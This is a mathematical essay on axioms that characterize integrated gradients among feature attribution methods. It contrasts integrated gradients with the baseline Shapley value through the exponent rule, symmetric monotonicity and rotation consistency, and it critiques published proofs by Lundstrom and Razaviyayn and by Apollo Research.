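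The other repair keeps these networks but replaces the Taylor polynomials with polynomials whose partial derivatives converge uniformly to those of $F$, like those used above to extend the proportionality theorem beyond polynomials. The new condition is that the attributions for such polynomials always converge to those for $F$, as they do for IG. Together with linearity and the exponent rule, this condition singles out IG for all models with continuous partial derivatives, a larger class than the original theorem was meant to cover. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn already use such polynomials in their theorem on symmetric monotonicity.

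For $1/(1+x^2)$ it is enough to expand around the midpoint, 1, instead of the baseline. The singularities are $\sqrt2$ away from the midpoint and the ends of the interval are only 1 away, so the series converges on the whole interval. The attributions for the Taylor polynomials of degree 1, 5 and 9 are −1, −0.75 and −0.8125, which approach −0.8. Each polynomial is also a combination of monomials centred at the baseline, so the exponent rule still applies.

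Neither version of the continuity condition distinguishes IG from the baseline Shapley value, so only the exponent rule separates the two methods. If polynomials converge to the model at the corners of the box between baseline and input, their Shapley values also converge to the model's.

### The case for counting exponents

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's reason for the rule is that a feature should get credit in proportion to the number of times the model multiplies by it to compute the output. The earlier argument about splitting a savings account supports this, because we can split a power in the same way. Suppose a model multiplies 101 features, each with baseline 0 and input value 2. The features are interchangeable, so IG and the baseline Shapley value both give each of them $1/101$ of the output. If 100 of the features always equal one another, an analyst can merge them into one. The model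 becomes $x_1^{100}x_2$, and its predictions stay the same.

Under IG, the merged feature gets the 100 columns' combined share, $100/101$, and the other feature keeps its $1/101$. Under the baseline Shapley value, the other feature's share rises from $1/101$ to $1/2$. This is a reason to count exponents if one thinks duplicate columns should not affect the other features.

The exponents also measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. Increasing the first feature's distance from the baseline by 1% multiplies the output by 2.7. The same change in the second feature increases the output by 1%.

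Nor does every rule that rewards larger exponents work as well. Suppose we divide monomials in proportion to the squares of the exponents, so that $x_1x_2^2$ gives $(\tfrac15,\tfrac45)$. This rule looks just as reasonable, and it satisfies completeness, dummy and symmetry for polynomials. But consider

$$x_1(1-x_2)^4=x_1-4x_1x_2+6x_1x_2^2-4x_1x_2^3+x_1x_2^4$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Under the squared rule $x_1$ gets $1-\tfrac42+\tfrac65-\tfrac4{10}+\tfrac1{17}\approx-0.14$, even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the output. IG gives it 0.2. The exponent rule is therefore compatible with non-decreasing positivity (NDP) in a way that a casually chosen rule may not be. Equal division passes this test as well, however, giving $x_1$ an attribution of 0.5.

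### The case for equal shares

Equal division starts from what happens when a feature is missing. Deng and colleagues read a monomial as an AND pattern, with a face detector as their example. One of its Taylor terms is the square of the eye feature times the nose feature times the mouth feature. Masking any one of the three removes the whole term. If credit depends on what would be lost without a feature, each should get a third, whereas IG gives half to the eye and a quarter each to the nose and the mouth. Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for a fair division:

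- A feature gets the whole of any effect it has by itself.
- Only the features involved in an interaction share its effect.
- Their shares add up to the whole effect.

Both methods satisfy all three, so these principles do not settle the matter.

The example with exponents 100 and 1 is also less favourable to IG than it looks. The equal split seems wrong partly because $2^{100}$ is so much larger than 2, but the exponent rule ignores the size of the factors. If the first feature moves by 1 and the second by 1,000, the output is $1^{100}\cdot1000=1000$, and IG still attributes about 990 of it to the first feature, even though that feature only multiplies the output by 1. It is fair to answer that the sizes depend on the units, as affine scale invariance (ASI) implies, but then the size of $2^{100}$ cannot count in favour of the rule either.

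When a feature can only be present or absent, the exponent may have no meaning. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ take only the values 0 and 1, then $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are equal on every possible input. IG gives $x_1$ almost all the credit in the first model and half in the second, only because the formulas differ at intermediate values that never occur.

A separate objection is that the theorem is circular. Given linearity and continuity, a method's attributions for monomials determine its attributions for all other functions, so assuming IG's attributions for monomials amounts to assuming IG. The same argument could "characterize" any other linear and continuous method by its own rule for monomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do this for two methods that attribute outputs to groups of features, and they cite a similar result for the Shapley value, which is the only linear method that divides every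 synergy equally. They suggest other weights for monomials might be preferable in some settings, and they doubt that a single best method exists.

The objection is correct about the theorem's logic, but the theorem is still useful because it reduces a disagreement about all models to one about products of powers. The axioms of the proportionality theorem also imply the exponent rule, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive it again from symmetric monotonicity. Anyone who finds those axioms convincing has independent grounds for the rule. Otherwise, the remaining support is the intuition about counting multiplications, which is reasonable for quantities such as length or income that can take every value between baseline and input, but much weaker for a word that is either in a sentence or not.

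## Symmetric monotonicity

The exponent rule for monomials also follows from an axiom that makes no reference to monomials, paths or units and comes from a problem in accounting. A firm that makes several products with shared facilities has to divide the cost among them, and the method it chooses can give product managers a reason to alter production in their own favour. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, argued that the method should reward efficiency. If a product's marginal cost falls at every level of output, the cost charged to it per unit should not rise. Young proved that the Aumann–Shapley rule, the economists' version of IG, is the only "symmetric" method with this property.

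Reasonable-looking methods can fail this test. Wang's method, which divides the cost in proportion to demand times marginal cost, charges the first product 0.67 for the cost function $x_1+x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$. Suppose the first manager reduces her marginal cost from 1 to 0.9 while the second product moves to a cheaper process, so that the cost becomes $0.9x_1+x_2$. Wang's method then charges the first product 0.90, so her bill rises by 35% even though her product is cheaper to make. Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, her bill falls from 1 to 0.9.

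### Attribution per unit of change

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapted the idea to attribution. In cost sharing, the price of a product is its share of the cost divided by the quantity. The counterpart for a model is a feature's attribution divided by its change from baseline to input, $A_i/\Delta_i$. *Monotonicity* has two parts:

- If feature $i$ changes and $\partial_iF\le\partial_iG$ everywhere in the box between $x'$ and $x$, then
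$$\frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{\Delta_i}\le\frac{A_i(x,x',G)}{\Delta_i}.$$
- If feature $i$ does not change, its attribution is zero.

We need to divide each attribution by the change in its feature because some features decrease. Suppose an applicant's debt falls from 10 to 2 (in thousands of dollars), and each thousand of debt lowers her credit score by 3 points in one model and by 5 in another. The attribution to debt is then 24 points in the first model and 40 in the second. The second model has the smaller slope, −5 instead of −3, but the larger attribution. Dividing the attributions by the change in debt, −8, gives −3 for the first model and −5 for the second, which puts them in the same order as the slopes.

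Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the second part as a limit of the first. The attribution per unit lies between the smallest and the largest slope, so the attribution shrinks to zero as the change does. This argument assumes that the method varies continuously with the input, so the second part is a separate but mild assumption.

For smooth models, adding monotonicity to completeness, linearity and dummy has the same effect as adding non-decreasing positivity (NDP). By linearity, we can compare the attributions for $F$ and $G$ by looking at $G-F$, whose slope in feature $i$ is never negative. We saw that under NDP and the other three axioms, feature $i$ cannot receive a negative attribution per unit in such a model. IG, the baseline Shapley value and every other ensemble of monotone path methods therefore satisfy monotonicity.

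### Comparing different features

*Symmetric monotonicity* extends the comparison to two different features. If features $i$ and $j$ both change, and $\partial_iF\le\partial_jG$ everywhere in the box, the axiom requires

$$\frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{\Delta_i}\le\frac{A_j(x,x',G)}{\Delta_j}.$$

As before, features that do not change get zero attribution. If the two derivatives are equal everywhere, the inequality holds in both directions, so the attributions per unit of change are also equal. "Symmetric" here means that the axiom treats features alike, so a given slope counts for the same amount whichever feature it belongs to. The name does not refer to symmetric models.

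Take $F=x_1x_2$ and $G=x_2^2/2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,3)$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ and the derivative of $G$ with respect to $x_2$ are both $x_2$. Since $G$ depends only on $x_2$, dummy and completeness assign its whole increase of 4.5 to the second feature, which is 1.5 per unit of change in $x_2$. By symmetric monotonicity, the first feature must also get 1.5 per unit under $F$. It changes by 2, so its attribution is 3. The total increase in $F$ is 6, so the second feature gets the other 3.

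The baseline Shapley value gives $(3,3)$ here as well, but it violates the axiom on $x_1x_2^2$. The derivative of $x_1x_2^2$ with respect to its first feature equals the derivative of $x_2^3/3$ with respect to its second, since both are $x_2^2$. The second model depends on a single feature, so at $(1,1)$ any method with dummy and completeness gives that feature $\tfrac13$ per unit. The axiom requires the same for the first feature of $x_1x_2^2$, but the baseline Shapley value gives it $\tfrac12$.

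Proportionality is a special case. If $F$ depends only on the sum of its features, all its partial derivatives are equal, so every feature that changes gets the same attribution per unit.

### The published proof

Theorem 10 of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn states that, for real-analytic models, IG is the only attribution method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. IG satisfies symmetric monotonicity because its attribution per unit change in a feature is the average of the partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and a larger derivative has a larger average.

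To prove uniqueness, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn begin with monomials and repeat the comparison above. We found that the first feature gets $\tfrac13$ of $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, so by completeness the second gets $\tfrac23$. The derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, which is also the derivative of $x_1x_2^2$ with respect to $x_2$. The first feature of $x_1^2x_2$ must therefore also get $\tfrac23$, and the second gets $\tfrac13$.

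In general, let $y_i$ be the distance of feature $i$ from its baseline, and let $F=y_1^{m_1}\cdots y_n^{m_n}$. To find the attribution of feature $i$, move one of its powers to the last feature and adjust the coefficient:

$$G=\frac{m_i}{m_n+1}\;y_1^{m_1}\cdots y_i^{m_i-1}\cdots y_n^{m_n+1}.$$

Then $\partial_iF=\partial_nG$, so feature $i$'s attribution per unit under $F$ equals the last feature's under $G$. If $G$ still contains other features, we repeat the step until only the last feature remains, and it gets the full value. Working back up, each step confirms that a feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn organize this as an induction in which $G$ always comes before $F$.

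The published argument divides by the change in the last feature, so it fails if that feature has the same value in the baseline and the input. Any feature that changes can take its place.

Linearity extends the result to polynomials, and other models follow by the kind of approximation used for the proportionality theorem. If the $i$-th partial derivative of a polynomial $P$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of that of $F$ throughout the box, then

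$$\partial_i(P-\varepsilon x_i)\;\le\;\partial_iF\;\le\;\partial_i(P+\varepsilon x_i).$$

By monotonicity, the method's attribution per unit under $F$ lies between IG's values for the two polynomials, and so does IG's value for $F$. These bounds differ by $2\varepsilon$, so letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero shows that the method agrees with IG.

### Fewer axioms are enough

The dummy axiom is redundant in the theorem because it follows from linearity and monotonicity. If $F$ does not depend on feature $i$, its slope in that feature is zero everywhere, as is the zero function's. Linearity makes all attributions zero for the zero function, so monotonicity makes feature $i$'s attribution zero under $F$ too.

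More surprisingly, we can keep dummy and drop linearity. We write $\Phi(h)$ for the attribution per unit change in a feature whose partial derivative is $h$. By symmetric monotonicity, $\Phi(h)$ is the same for every model and every changed feature with that derivative. We will find $\Phi(x_2^2+x_2)$ for baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$ without treating the two terms separately.

1. The model $x_1x_2^2+x_1x_2$ has this derivative in $x_1$, and its derivative in $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2+x_1$. Its value is 2, so $\Phi(x_2^2+x_2)=2-\Phi(2x_1x_2+x_1)$.
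2. The model $x_1^2x_2+x_1^2/2$ has the derivative $2x_1x_2+x_1$ in $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ in $x_2$. Its value is $\tfrac32$, so $\Phi(2x_1x_2+x_1)=\tfrac32-\Phi(x_1^2)$.
3. The model $x_1^3/3$ has the derivative $x_1^2$ in $x_1$ and zero in $x_2$. By dummy and completeness, $\Phi(x_1^2)=\tfrac13$.

Working backwards gives $\tfrac76$ and then $\tfrac56$, which is IG's answer. Each step lowers the degree in the features other than the first, so the procedure ends for every polynomial, with any number of features. The procedure never uses the attributions for a sum of models. The argument with $\varepsilon$ doesn't need linearity either, because $P-\varepsilon x_i$ and $P+\varepsilon x_i$ are also polynomials.

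If we drop both linearity and dummy, uniqueness fails only when the changes in the features sum to zero. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,-1)$, for example, we could add $(1,-1)$ to IG's attributions for every model. Their sum stays the same and each attribution per unit of change rises by 1, so completeness and symmetric monotonicity still hold. In cost sharing, demands are never negative, so they cannot cancel in this way. Young's theorem also does not assume additivity, which he presented as a merit.

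### A derivation from averages

A second derivation shows more directly why the path must be straight. Its first step resembles one Samet and Tauman used for prices, but the derivation does not come from the papers on IG. We keep all four axioms and consider only features that change.

As in the discussion of Friedman's theorem, the attribution per unit of feature $i$ is a weighted total of the values of $\partial_iF$ over the box, with non-negative weights. (The standard result behind this is the Riesz representation theorem.) For the model $x_i$, the slope is 1 and the attribution per unit is 1, so the weights add up to one and the total is an average. With one-feature monotonicity, each feature could have its own weights. Symmetric monotonicity requires the same weights $\mu$ for all of them:

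$$\frac{A_i(x,x',F)}{\Delta_i}=\int\partial_iF(y)\,d\mu(y)\quad\text{for every changed feature } i.$$

Completeness then determines $\mu$. Take the exponential function

$$F(y)=e^{a_1(y_1-x_1')+\dots+a_n(y_n-x_n')},$$

which has $\partial_iF=a_iF$, and let $s=a_1\Delta_1+\dots+a_n\Delta_n$. The attributions sum to $s\int F\,d\mu$, and the output rises from 1 to $e^s$. For $s\neq0$ it follows that

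$$\int F\,d\mu=\frac{e^s-1}{s}=\int_0^1e^{ts}\,dt.$$

The last integral is the uniform average of $F$ along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. (The case $s=0$ follows by continuity.) The averages of all exponential functions form the moment generating function of $\mu$, which determines any distribution on a bounded box. So $\mu$ must be the uniform distribution on that line, and the attributions are those of IG.

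A single polynomial shows that all the weight lies on the line. Let $u_i=(y_i-x_i')/\Delta_i$ be the fraction of the distance from baseline to input that feature $i$ has covered, and take $F=u_1(u_1-u_2)^2$. This function is zero at both the baseline and the input, so its attributions sum to zero. Their sum is also the weighted average of $(u_1-u_2)^2$, because the other terms cancel. Since a square is never negative, this average can be zero only if all the weight lies where $u_1=u_2$.

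The earlier picture of a flow from baseline to input gives the same result. With common weights, the flow in each direction $i$ is proportional to $\Delta_i$ at every point, so the flow always points along the straight line from baseline to input. Since it starts at the baseline, it stays on that line.

The baseline Shapley value uses different weights for different features. With two features, it averages the first feature's slope over the two edges of the box where $u_2=0$ and $u_2=1$, and the second feature's slope over the two edges where $u_1=0$ and $u_1=1$. When the slope is $x_2^2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, the first average is $\tfrac12(0+1)=\tfrac12$ and the second is $\int_0^1t^2\,dt=\tfrac13$, which are the two values that violated the axiom.

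Samet and Tauman also derive common weights, but theirs lie on the straight line from the start. Their axioms are additivity, positivity, invariance to changes of units, such as kilograms to tons, and consistency, under which red and blue cars have the same price if they cost the same to produce. The symmetric monotonicity theorem makes no assumption about units, and its proof never converts the model to new units, so it holds on any box of feature values, including boxes that exclude zero and one.

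### Features with different units

One-feature monotonicity is easy to accept. If one model responds more strongly to income than another does at every point, income should not get less credit per dollar in the first model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain this form in detail but extend it to comparisons between different features without further argument, even though that extension is what excludes the baseline Shapley value.

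One worry is that the axiom compares slopes in different units. Suppose one model gives an applicant 3 points for every thousand dollars of income and another gives 5 points for every year of employment. Saying that 3 is less than 5 seems meaningless here, because the 3 becomes 30 if income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars.

Linearity removes this worry. Suppose that $\Delta_i\,\partial_iF\le\Delta_j\,\partial_jG$ everywhere in the box. Applying the axiom to the rescaled models $\Delta_iF$ and $\Delta_jG$ gives

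$$A_i(x,x',F)\le A_j(x,x',G).$$

Reversing the same step recovers the original axiom, so the two versions are equivalent for linear methods. The new version compares $\Delta_i\,\partial_iF$ with $\Delta_j\,\partial_jG$, which are both in units of the output. If income rises by 20,000 dollars and employment by 2 years, it compares 60 points with 10 points, whatever units the bank uses for its features.

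Affine scale invariance (ASI) would also make the choice of units irrelevant, but it cannot justify comparing features. The baseline Shapley value satisfies ASI and still violates symmetric monotonicity in every choice of units, because its two attributions per unit in the example are $b^2/2$ and $b^2/3$ at any input $(a,b)$ with $a,b>0$.

Removing the units leaves a comparison of equal fractions of each feature's change from baseline to input. If moving income another 1% of the way always adds at least as much to the model's output as moving employment another 1% of the way, income must get at least as much credit. As with ASI, the result still depends on whether the model takes a plot of land's area or its side length as input.

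### Whose value sets the slope

The more serious difficulty is that two features can have the same slope for different reasons. In the earlier example, a square plot with side length $s$ and price $p$ per unit area is worth $ps^2$, so the slope in $p$ is $s^2$. The slope in $s$ of the model $s^3/3$ is also $s^2$, so symmetric monotonicity treats the two cases alike.

In the second model, $s$ has to pass through every length between 0 and 1, so the average slope is $\tfrac13$ without any further assumption. In the first, the credit for the price depends on how large the plot is while the price rises. The price gets all of the increase if the owner enlarges the plot first, and none if the price rises first. The baseline Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the price half. Symmetric monotonicity requires the plot to count as passing evenly through all sizes while the price rises,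 which gives the price a third. But IG and the Shapley value disagree about what to assume about the other features while one feature changes, and the axiom settles this by treating another feature's value like the feature's own.

We can argue for doing so by thinking of each feature's change as many small steps. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, describes a theorem of this kind that he and Monderer published in 1988. It concerns cooperative games in which every player is too small to matter alone. If a group and every part of it contribute at least as much in one game as in another, *strong positivity* requires that the group receive at least as much in the first game. For sufficiently smooth games, the Aumann–Shapley value is the only symmetric way to divide the whole payoff that satisfies strong positivity. Like Young's theorem, this one does not assume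 linearity.

Here symmetry means that relabelling the players relabels their payoffs in the same way. If the players are small steps in income and small steps in employment, symmetry treats the two kinds of step alike, much as symmetric monotonicity does. Someone who thinks credit should be assigned to steps therefore has a good reason to accept symmetric monotonicity. The baseline Shapley value applies symmetry to whole features instead, so a step in income need not count the same as a step in employment.

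Like the exponent rule, this argument is much weaker for features that can only be present or absent, because they have no intermediate steps.

Symmetric monotonicity leads to the same strange results as proportionality, even for continuous features. In the repayment model, the scaled slopes $\Delta_i\,\partial_iF$ of income and debt are in the ratio $6:-5$ at every point, so symmetric monotonicity and linearity together again attribute 139 percentage points to income.

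## Consistency under rotation of the coordinates

The axiom sets so far take the features as given. That works for inputs such as pixels and incomes, but inside a network it is less clear what the features are. A hidden layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. If we multiply these activations by any invertible matrix $R$ and the next layer's weights by $R^{-1}$, the network still computes the same function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a description of the network that stays the same under such changes is likely to be easier to interpret.

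Affine scale invariance covers only rewritings that rescale or shift each activation separately. Bushnaq and several coauthors at Apollo Research proposed an axiom for rotations, which mix the activations. Apollo Research's short forum post *Interpretability* (2024) claims that this axiom, together with completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, singles out integrated gradients. Whether this is true depends on how we read the axiom.

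### Attribution between layers

Fix one input to the network. Let $x$ be the vector of activations it produces in some hidden layer, and let $F$ be a single activation in a later layer as a function of $x$. With a zero baseline, IG gives

$$A_j=x_j\int_0^1\partial_jF(tx)\,dt.$$

Repeating this for every activation in the later layer gives one number for each pair of activations. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) use these numbers in *The Local Interaction Basis* to draw a network as a graph, with thick lines between activations that interact strongly. They take the root mean square of each number over many inputs so that positive and negative attributions do not cancel. They acknowledge that the averaged numbers no longer satisfy completeness.

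In the post, completeness means that the attributions sum to $F(x)$, which requires $F(0)=0$. Bushnaq and colleagues ensure this by treating each layer's bias as the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1, which changes the attributions. For example, take a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-1)$, with $x_1=1$ and baseline 0. Its output rises from 0 to 1, and IG attributes the whole increase to $x_1$. With the extra activation $x_0=1$, the unit becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_0)$, both activations have baseline 0, and the attributions are 2 to $x_1$ and $-1$ to $x_0$.

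The slopes in this example are constant along the line, as they are in any layer of ReLU units written this way. IG therefore equals each activation times the slope at $x$, so no integration is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same formula as an approximation for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

### The axiom

An orthonormal basis is a set of perpendicular axes with a common unit of length. We can always choose one whose first axis points along the activation vector $x$, so that $x$ has the coordinates $(\|x\|,0,\dots,0)$, where $\|x\|$ is its length. *Consistency under coordinate transformations* requires that in this basis the first coordinate get the full attribution $F(x)$ and every other coordinate get zero. Apollo Research reasons that the other coordinates are not active and so cannot influence anything.

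The axiom concerns only the earlier layer. Rotating the later layer replaces its activations with weighted sums of the old ones, and linearity already determines the attributions for those sums.

IG satisfies the axiom because a straight line remains straight after a rotation. In the new basis, the line runs along the first axis, so only the first coordinate changes along it. But for a method with a bent path, we have to decide which path it uses in the new basis.

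### Choosing a new path

The axiom's wording suggests rewriting the activation vector and the model in the new coordinates, then applying the method as usual. The baseline and the input then differ only in the first coordinate. A monotone path between them cannot change any other coordinate, so it stays on the first axis, and the first coordinate receives the entire attribution.

Under this reading, the axiom excludes no ensemble of monotone path methods. Even the earlier path that loops around the box satisfies it. The baseline Shapley value satisfies the axiom because it has only one coordinate to switch. It also satisfies the other four, so the uniqueness claim is false under this reading.

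### Keeping the old path

Apollo Research's proof sketch instead applies the axiom by keeping the method's path from the original basis and considering the attributions this path gives to the new coordinates.

Take the path from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the rotated coordinates

$$u_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The input $(1,1)$ has the new coordinates $(\sqrt2,0)$. On the first stretch of the path, $u_1$ rises from 0 to $1/\sqrt2$ while $u_2$ falls from 0 to $-1/\sqrt2$. On the second, $u_1$ rises to $\sqrt2$ and $u_2$ returns to zero. For $F=u_1u_2$, the slope in $u_1$ is $u_2$, so the attribution to $u_1$ is

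$$\int u_2\,du_1=-\tfrac14-\tfrac14=-\tfrac12.$$

The output is zero at both ends, so $u_2$ gets $\tfrac12$. The axiom requires zero for both coordinates, and the path fails.

The table also includes the mirror-image path through $(0,1)$, the average of the two paths, and a second function. The average is the baseline Shapley value of the original basis, carried into the new one.

| Path | $u_1u_2$ | $u_1u_2^2$ |
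|---|---|---|
| Through $(1,0)$ | $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.236,\ -0.236)$ |
| Through $(0,1)$ | $(0.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(0.236,\ -0.236)$ |
| Average of the two | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(0.236,\ -0.236)$ |
| Straight line | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |

The errors of the two bent paths cancel for $u_1u_2$, so this function cannot be used to rule out averaging over the two paths. They do not cancel for $u_1u_2^2$, because its derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $u_2^2$, which has the same sign on both sides of the line.

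### From one path to an average

To exclude all averages, Apollo Research uses a function that falls off with distance from the line. Apart from a constant, it is

$$F=u_1\,e^{-c\,(u_2^2+\dots+u_n^2)},\qquad c>0.$$

According to the sketch, any bent monotone path gives a positive attribution to at least one direction perpendicular to $x$, and averaging cannot remove this attribution because monotone paths never give negative ones.

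This statement does not hold for all monotone paths. Both paths in the table are monotone in the original coordinates, yet each gives $u_2$ an attribution of about $-0.236$ for $u_1u_2^2$. The sketch needs the statement only for its own test function, where it holds with two features. For $c=1$, each of the two bent paths gives attributions of about $(1.21,0.20)$, which sum to 1.41.

With three or more features, the statement can fail even for the test function. Suppose a path moves $u_2$ away from zero while $u_3$ is zero, and back to zero while $u_3$ is large. Moving $u_2$ away lowers the output, but moving it back hardly raises the output, because the function is nearly flat that far from the line. The path's attribution to $u_2$ is then negative and could offset a positive one from another path.

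The conclusion survives if we look at the first coordinate instead. Let $r$ be the distance from the line. The attribution to $u_1$ is

$$\int e^{-cr^2}\,du_1.$$

On a monotone path every original feature moves toward its final value, so $u_1$, which measures progress in the direction of $x$, never decreases. The exponential equals 1 on the straight line and is smaller everywhere else, so a monotone path attributes $\|x\|$ to $u_1$ if it stays on the line and less if it leaves. The axiom requires the average attribution over all paths to equal $\|x\|$, so all the weight must lie on the straight line.

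### Doing without Friedman's theorem

The sketch has another gap at its start. Apollo Research cites Friedman for the claim that only monotone path methods and their averages satisfy the first four axioms. As we saw, this is false without non-decreasing positivity (NDP), so the proof also has to assume NDP.

We can also avoid paths. By the lemma used in the proof of the NDP theorem, linearity and dummy imply that the attribution of feature $j$ depends only on the slope $\partial_jF$, so $A_j(F)=L_j(\partial_jF)$ for some linear $L_j$. For a path method, $L_j(h)$ is the integral of $h$ along the path with respect to feature $j$.

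Let $U$ be the rotation, so that $u_k=\sum_jU_{kj}x_j$. Movements along a path combine in the same way as coordinates, so a path method carried into the new basis uses

$$L'_k=\sum_jU_{kj}L_j.$$

We can adopt this rule for every method with linearity and dummy. The axiom then requires $L'_k=0$ for $k\ge2$. It also requires $L'_1$ to turn the slope of any model in direction $u_1$ into the whole change in its output. Every smooth function $h$ is such a slope for some model, so

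$$L'_1(h)=\|x\|\int_0^1h(tx)\,dt.$$

Now rotate back. Since $U_{1j}=x_j/\|x\|$, we get $L_j=(x_j/\|x\|)\,L'_1$, and therefore

$$A_j(F)=x_j\int_0^1\partial_jF(tx)\,dt,$$

which is IG. For smooth models that accept all real numbers, the second reading thus singles out IG without NDP or Friedman's theorem. It also excludes the paths with loops.

The proof is short because the axiom fixes the attributions completely in one basis, and the rule for carrying a method over then fixes them in every other basis. This is a strong assumption, and as with the exponent rule for monomials, anyone who doubts IG can doubt the axiom too.

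### Should the path depend on the basis?

Apollo Research justifies the axiom on the grounds that an inactive coordinate cannot influence anything. This reason supports only the first reading and has no bearing on whether a method should keep its old path after a rotation.

A better argument supports the second reading. If no basis of a hidden layer is privileged, we should use the same path, or the same weighted set of paths, between two activation vectors in every basis. If we also require NDP in every basis, the paths must be monotone in every basis. One of these bases has an axis along $x$, and a path that is monotone in that basis cannot leave that axis.

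Independence of the basis does not by itself single out integrated gradients. In two dimensions, a method could average over two mirror-image arcs from the baseline to the activation vector, one on each side of the straight line between them. This method does not depend on the basis, but it gives $u_2$ a negative attribution for $u_1u_2^2$, as does the average of the two paths in the table.

Conductance, the method from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), violates the axiom. In the example with two hidden neurons, the activations end at $(1,0)$, which already lies on one axis, so the axiom requires attributions of $(0,0)$, but conductance gives $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$.

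Both answers are valid because they address different questions. Conductance describes how a change to the network's input passes through each neuron. The Apollo axiom suits the narrower question of how one layer depends on the layer before it, regardless of what produced the earlier layer's activations.

### What rotation does to the attributions

IG passes this axiom and uses the same line in every basis, but its attributions still depend on the axes. For $F=3x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, it gives 3 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, while in the rotated coordinates it gives 4 to $u_1$ and nothing to $u_2$.

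The second answer is also uninformative, since the axis along the activation vector gets all the attribution no matter what the model computes. Someone replying on behalf of the project makes this point in the discussion below Apollo Research's post. If we looked at one input at a time, every activation vector would become its own feature. We have to compare many inputs to find directions that the network uses repeatedly.

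So the basis has to come from somewhere else. Bushnaq and colleagues first take the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most, and discard directions with almost no variation. They then rotate the axes to line up with the directions to which the next layer responds most strongly. In small networks trained to classify images, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In GPT-2 small, a language model, the new directions were no easier to interpret than the principal components. These experiments compare two bases and use IG in both, so they are not evidence for IG over other attribution methods.

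Apollo Research also worries that a badly behaved method takes the network away from its normal activations. Suppose two neurons are equal on every input, and the next layer computes $x_1+10x_1(x_1-x_2)^2$. The second term is then always zero. At $(1,1)$ IG gives $(1,0)$, while the baseline Shapley value gives $(6,-5)$ because it evaluates the model at $(1,0)$, where the output is 11. This favours IG, but IG avoids the problem only partly. If the next layer computes $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$, the second term is again always zero, yet both methods give $(11,-10)$. IG stays on the line $x_1=x_2$, but the gradients it uses also depend on how the function changes as you move off that line. Discarding the direction $x_1-x_2$, in which the activations never vary, solves the problem in both cases.

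### Features with names

Rotations make much less sense for the inputs of a credit model. No applicant would ask about an axis that mixes income with years of employment. Which axes are perpendicular also depends on the units. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular if we record income in thousands of dollars, but in dollars they become $(1000,1)$ and $(1000,-1)$, which are not. A path that depends on the basis is fine for such features, since we want attributions for those particular features.

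Most inputs fall somewhere in between. The coordinates of a word embedding have no individual meaning, so the argument about hidden layers applies almost unchanged. Images have a natural basis in their pixels, but engineers also describe them by their spatial frequencies, which can form an orthonormal basis for the same data.

Hidden layers also have a preferred basis to some extent, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the values before they enter the ReLU generally changes what the network computes, although the next layer can undo any rotation applied after the ReLU.

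## Which functions the theorems cover

In a uniqueness theorem, only one method satisfies certain axioms on a given class of functions, so the result can depend on the class. In a larger class, each axiom applies to more models and can exclude more methods. But a larger class also contains more models whose attributions the axioms have to determine, and IG is undefined for some of them.

### Multilinear functions

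IG and the baseline Shapley value coincide on multilinear functions, where each product contains a feature at most once, and the exponent rule for monomials shows why. Write each feature as its baseline value plus its distance $y_i$ from the baseline, and multiply out:

$$x_1x_2=x_1'x_2'+x_2'y_1+x_1'y_2+y_1y_2.$$

IG divides a product of features' distances from the baseline in proportion to their exponents. If no exponent is above 1, each of the $k$ features gets $1/k$ of the product, as under the baseline Shapley value. Both methods are linear, so they agree on every sum of such products. They still agree if we add functions of one feature each, such as $e^{x_1}$, because both assign the whole change in such a function to its only feature.

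Sun and Sundararajan give an example from investment, where an asset class contributes its weight in the portfolio times its return. If the benchmark holds 40% in an asset class and earns 5% on it, while a fund holds 60% and earns 10%, the contribution is 2 percentage points for the benchmark and 6 for the fund. The standard analysis attributes 1 point of the 4-point difference to the weight, 2 to the return, and 1 to a separate interaction term. IG and the baseline Shapley value both split the interaction term evenly, which gives 1.5 points to the weight and 2.5 to the return.

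The agreement also saves computation. A product of $n$ features can have different values at all $2^n$ corners of the box between baseline and input, but Sun and Sundararajan compute a feature's share in $O(n^2)$ steps.

They also proved a converse. If the two methods agree on $F$ for every baseline and input, then $F$ is a multilinear function plus functions of one feature each. With two increasing features, the line of IG cuts the box into a half below it and a half above it, and

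$$\mathrm{BS}_2-\mathrm{IG}_2=\frac12\left(\int_{\text{below}}\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}-\int_{\text{above}}\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\right).$$

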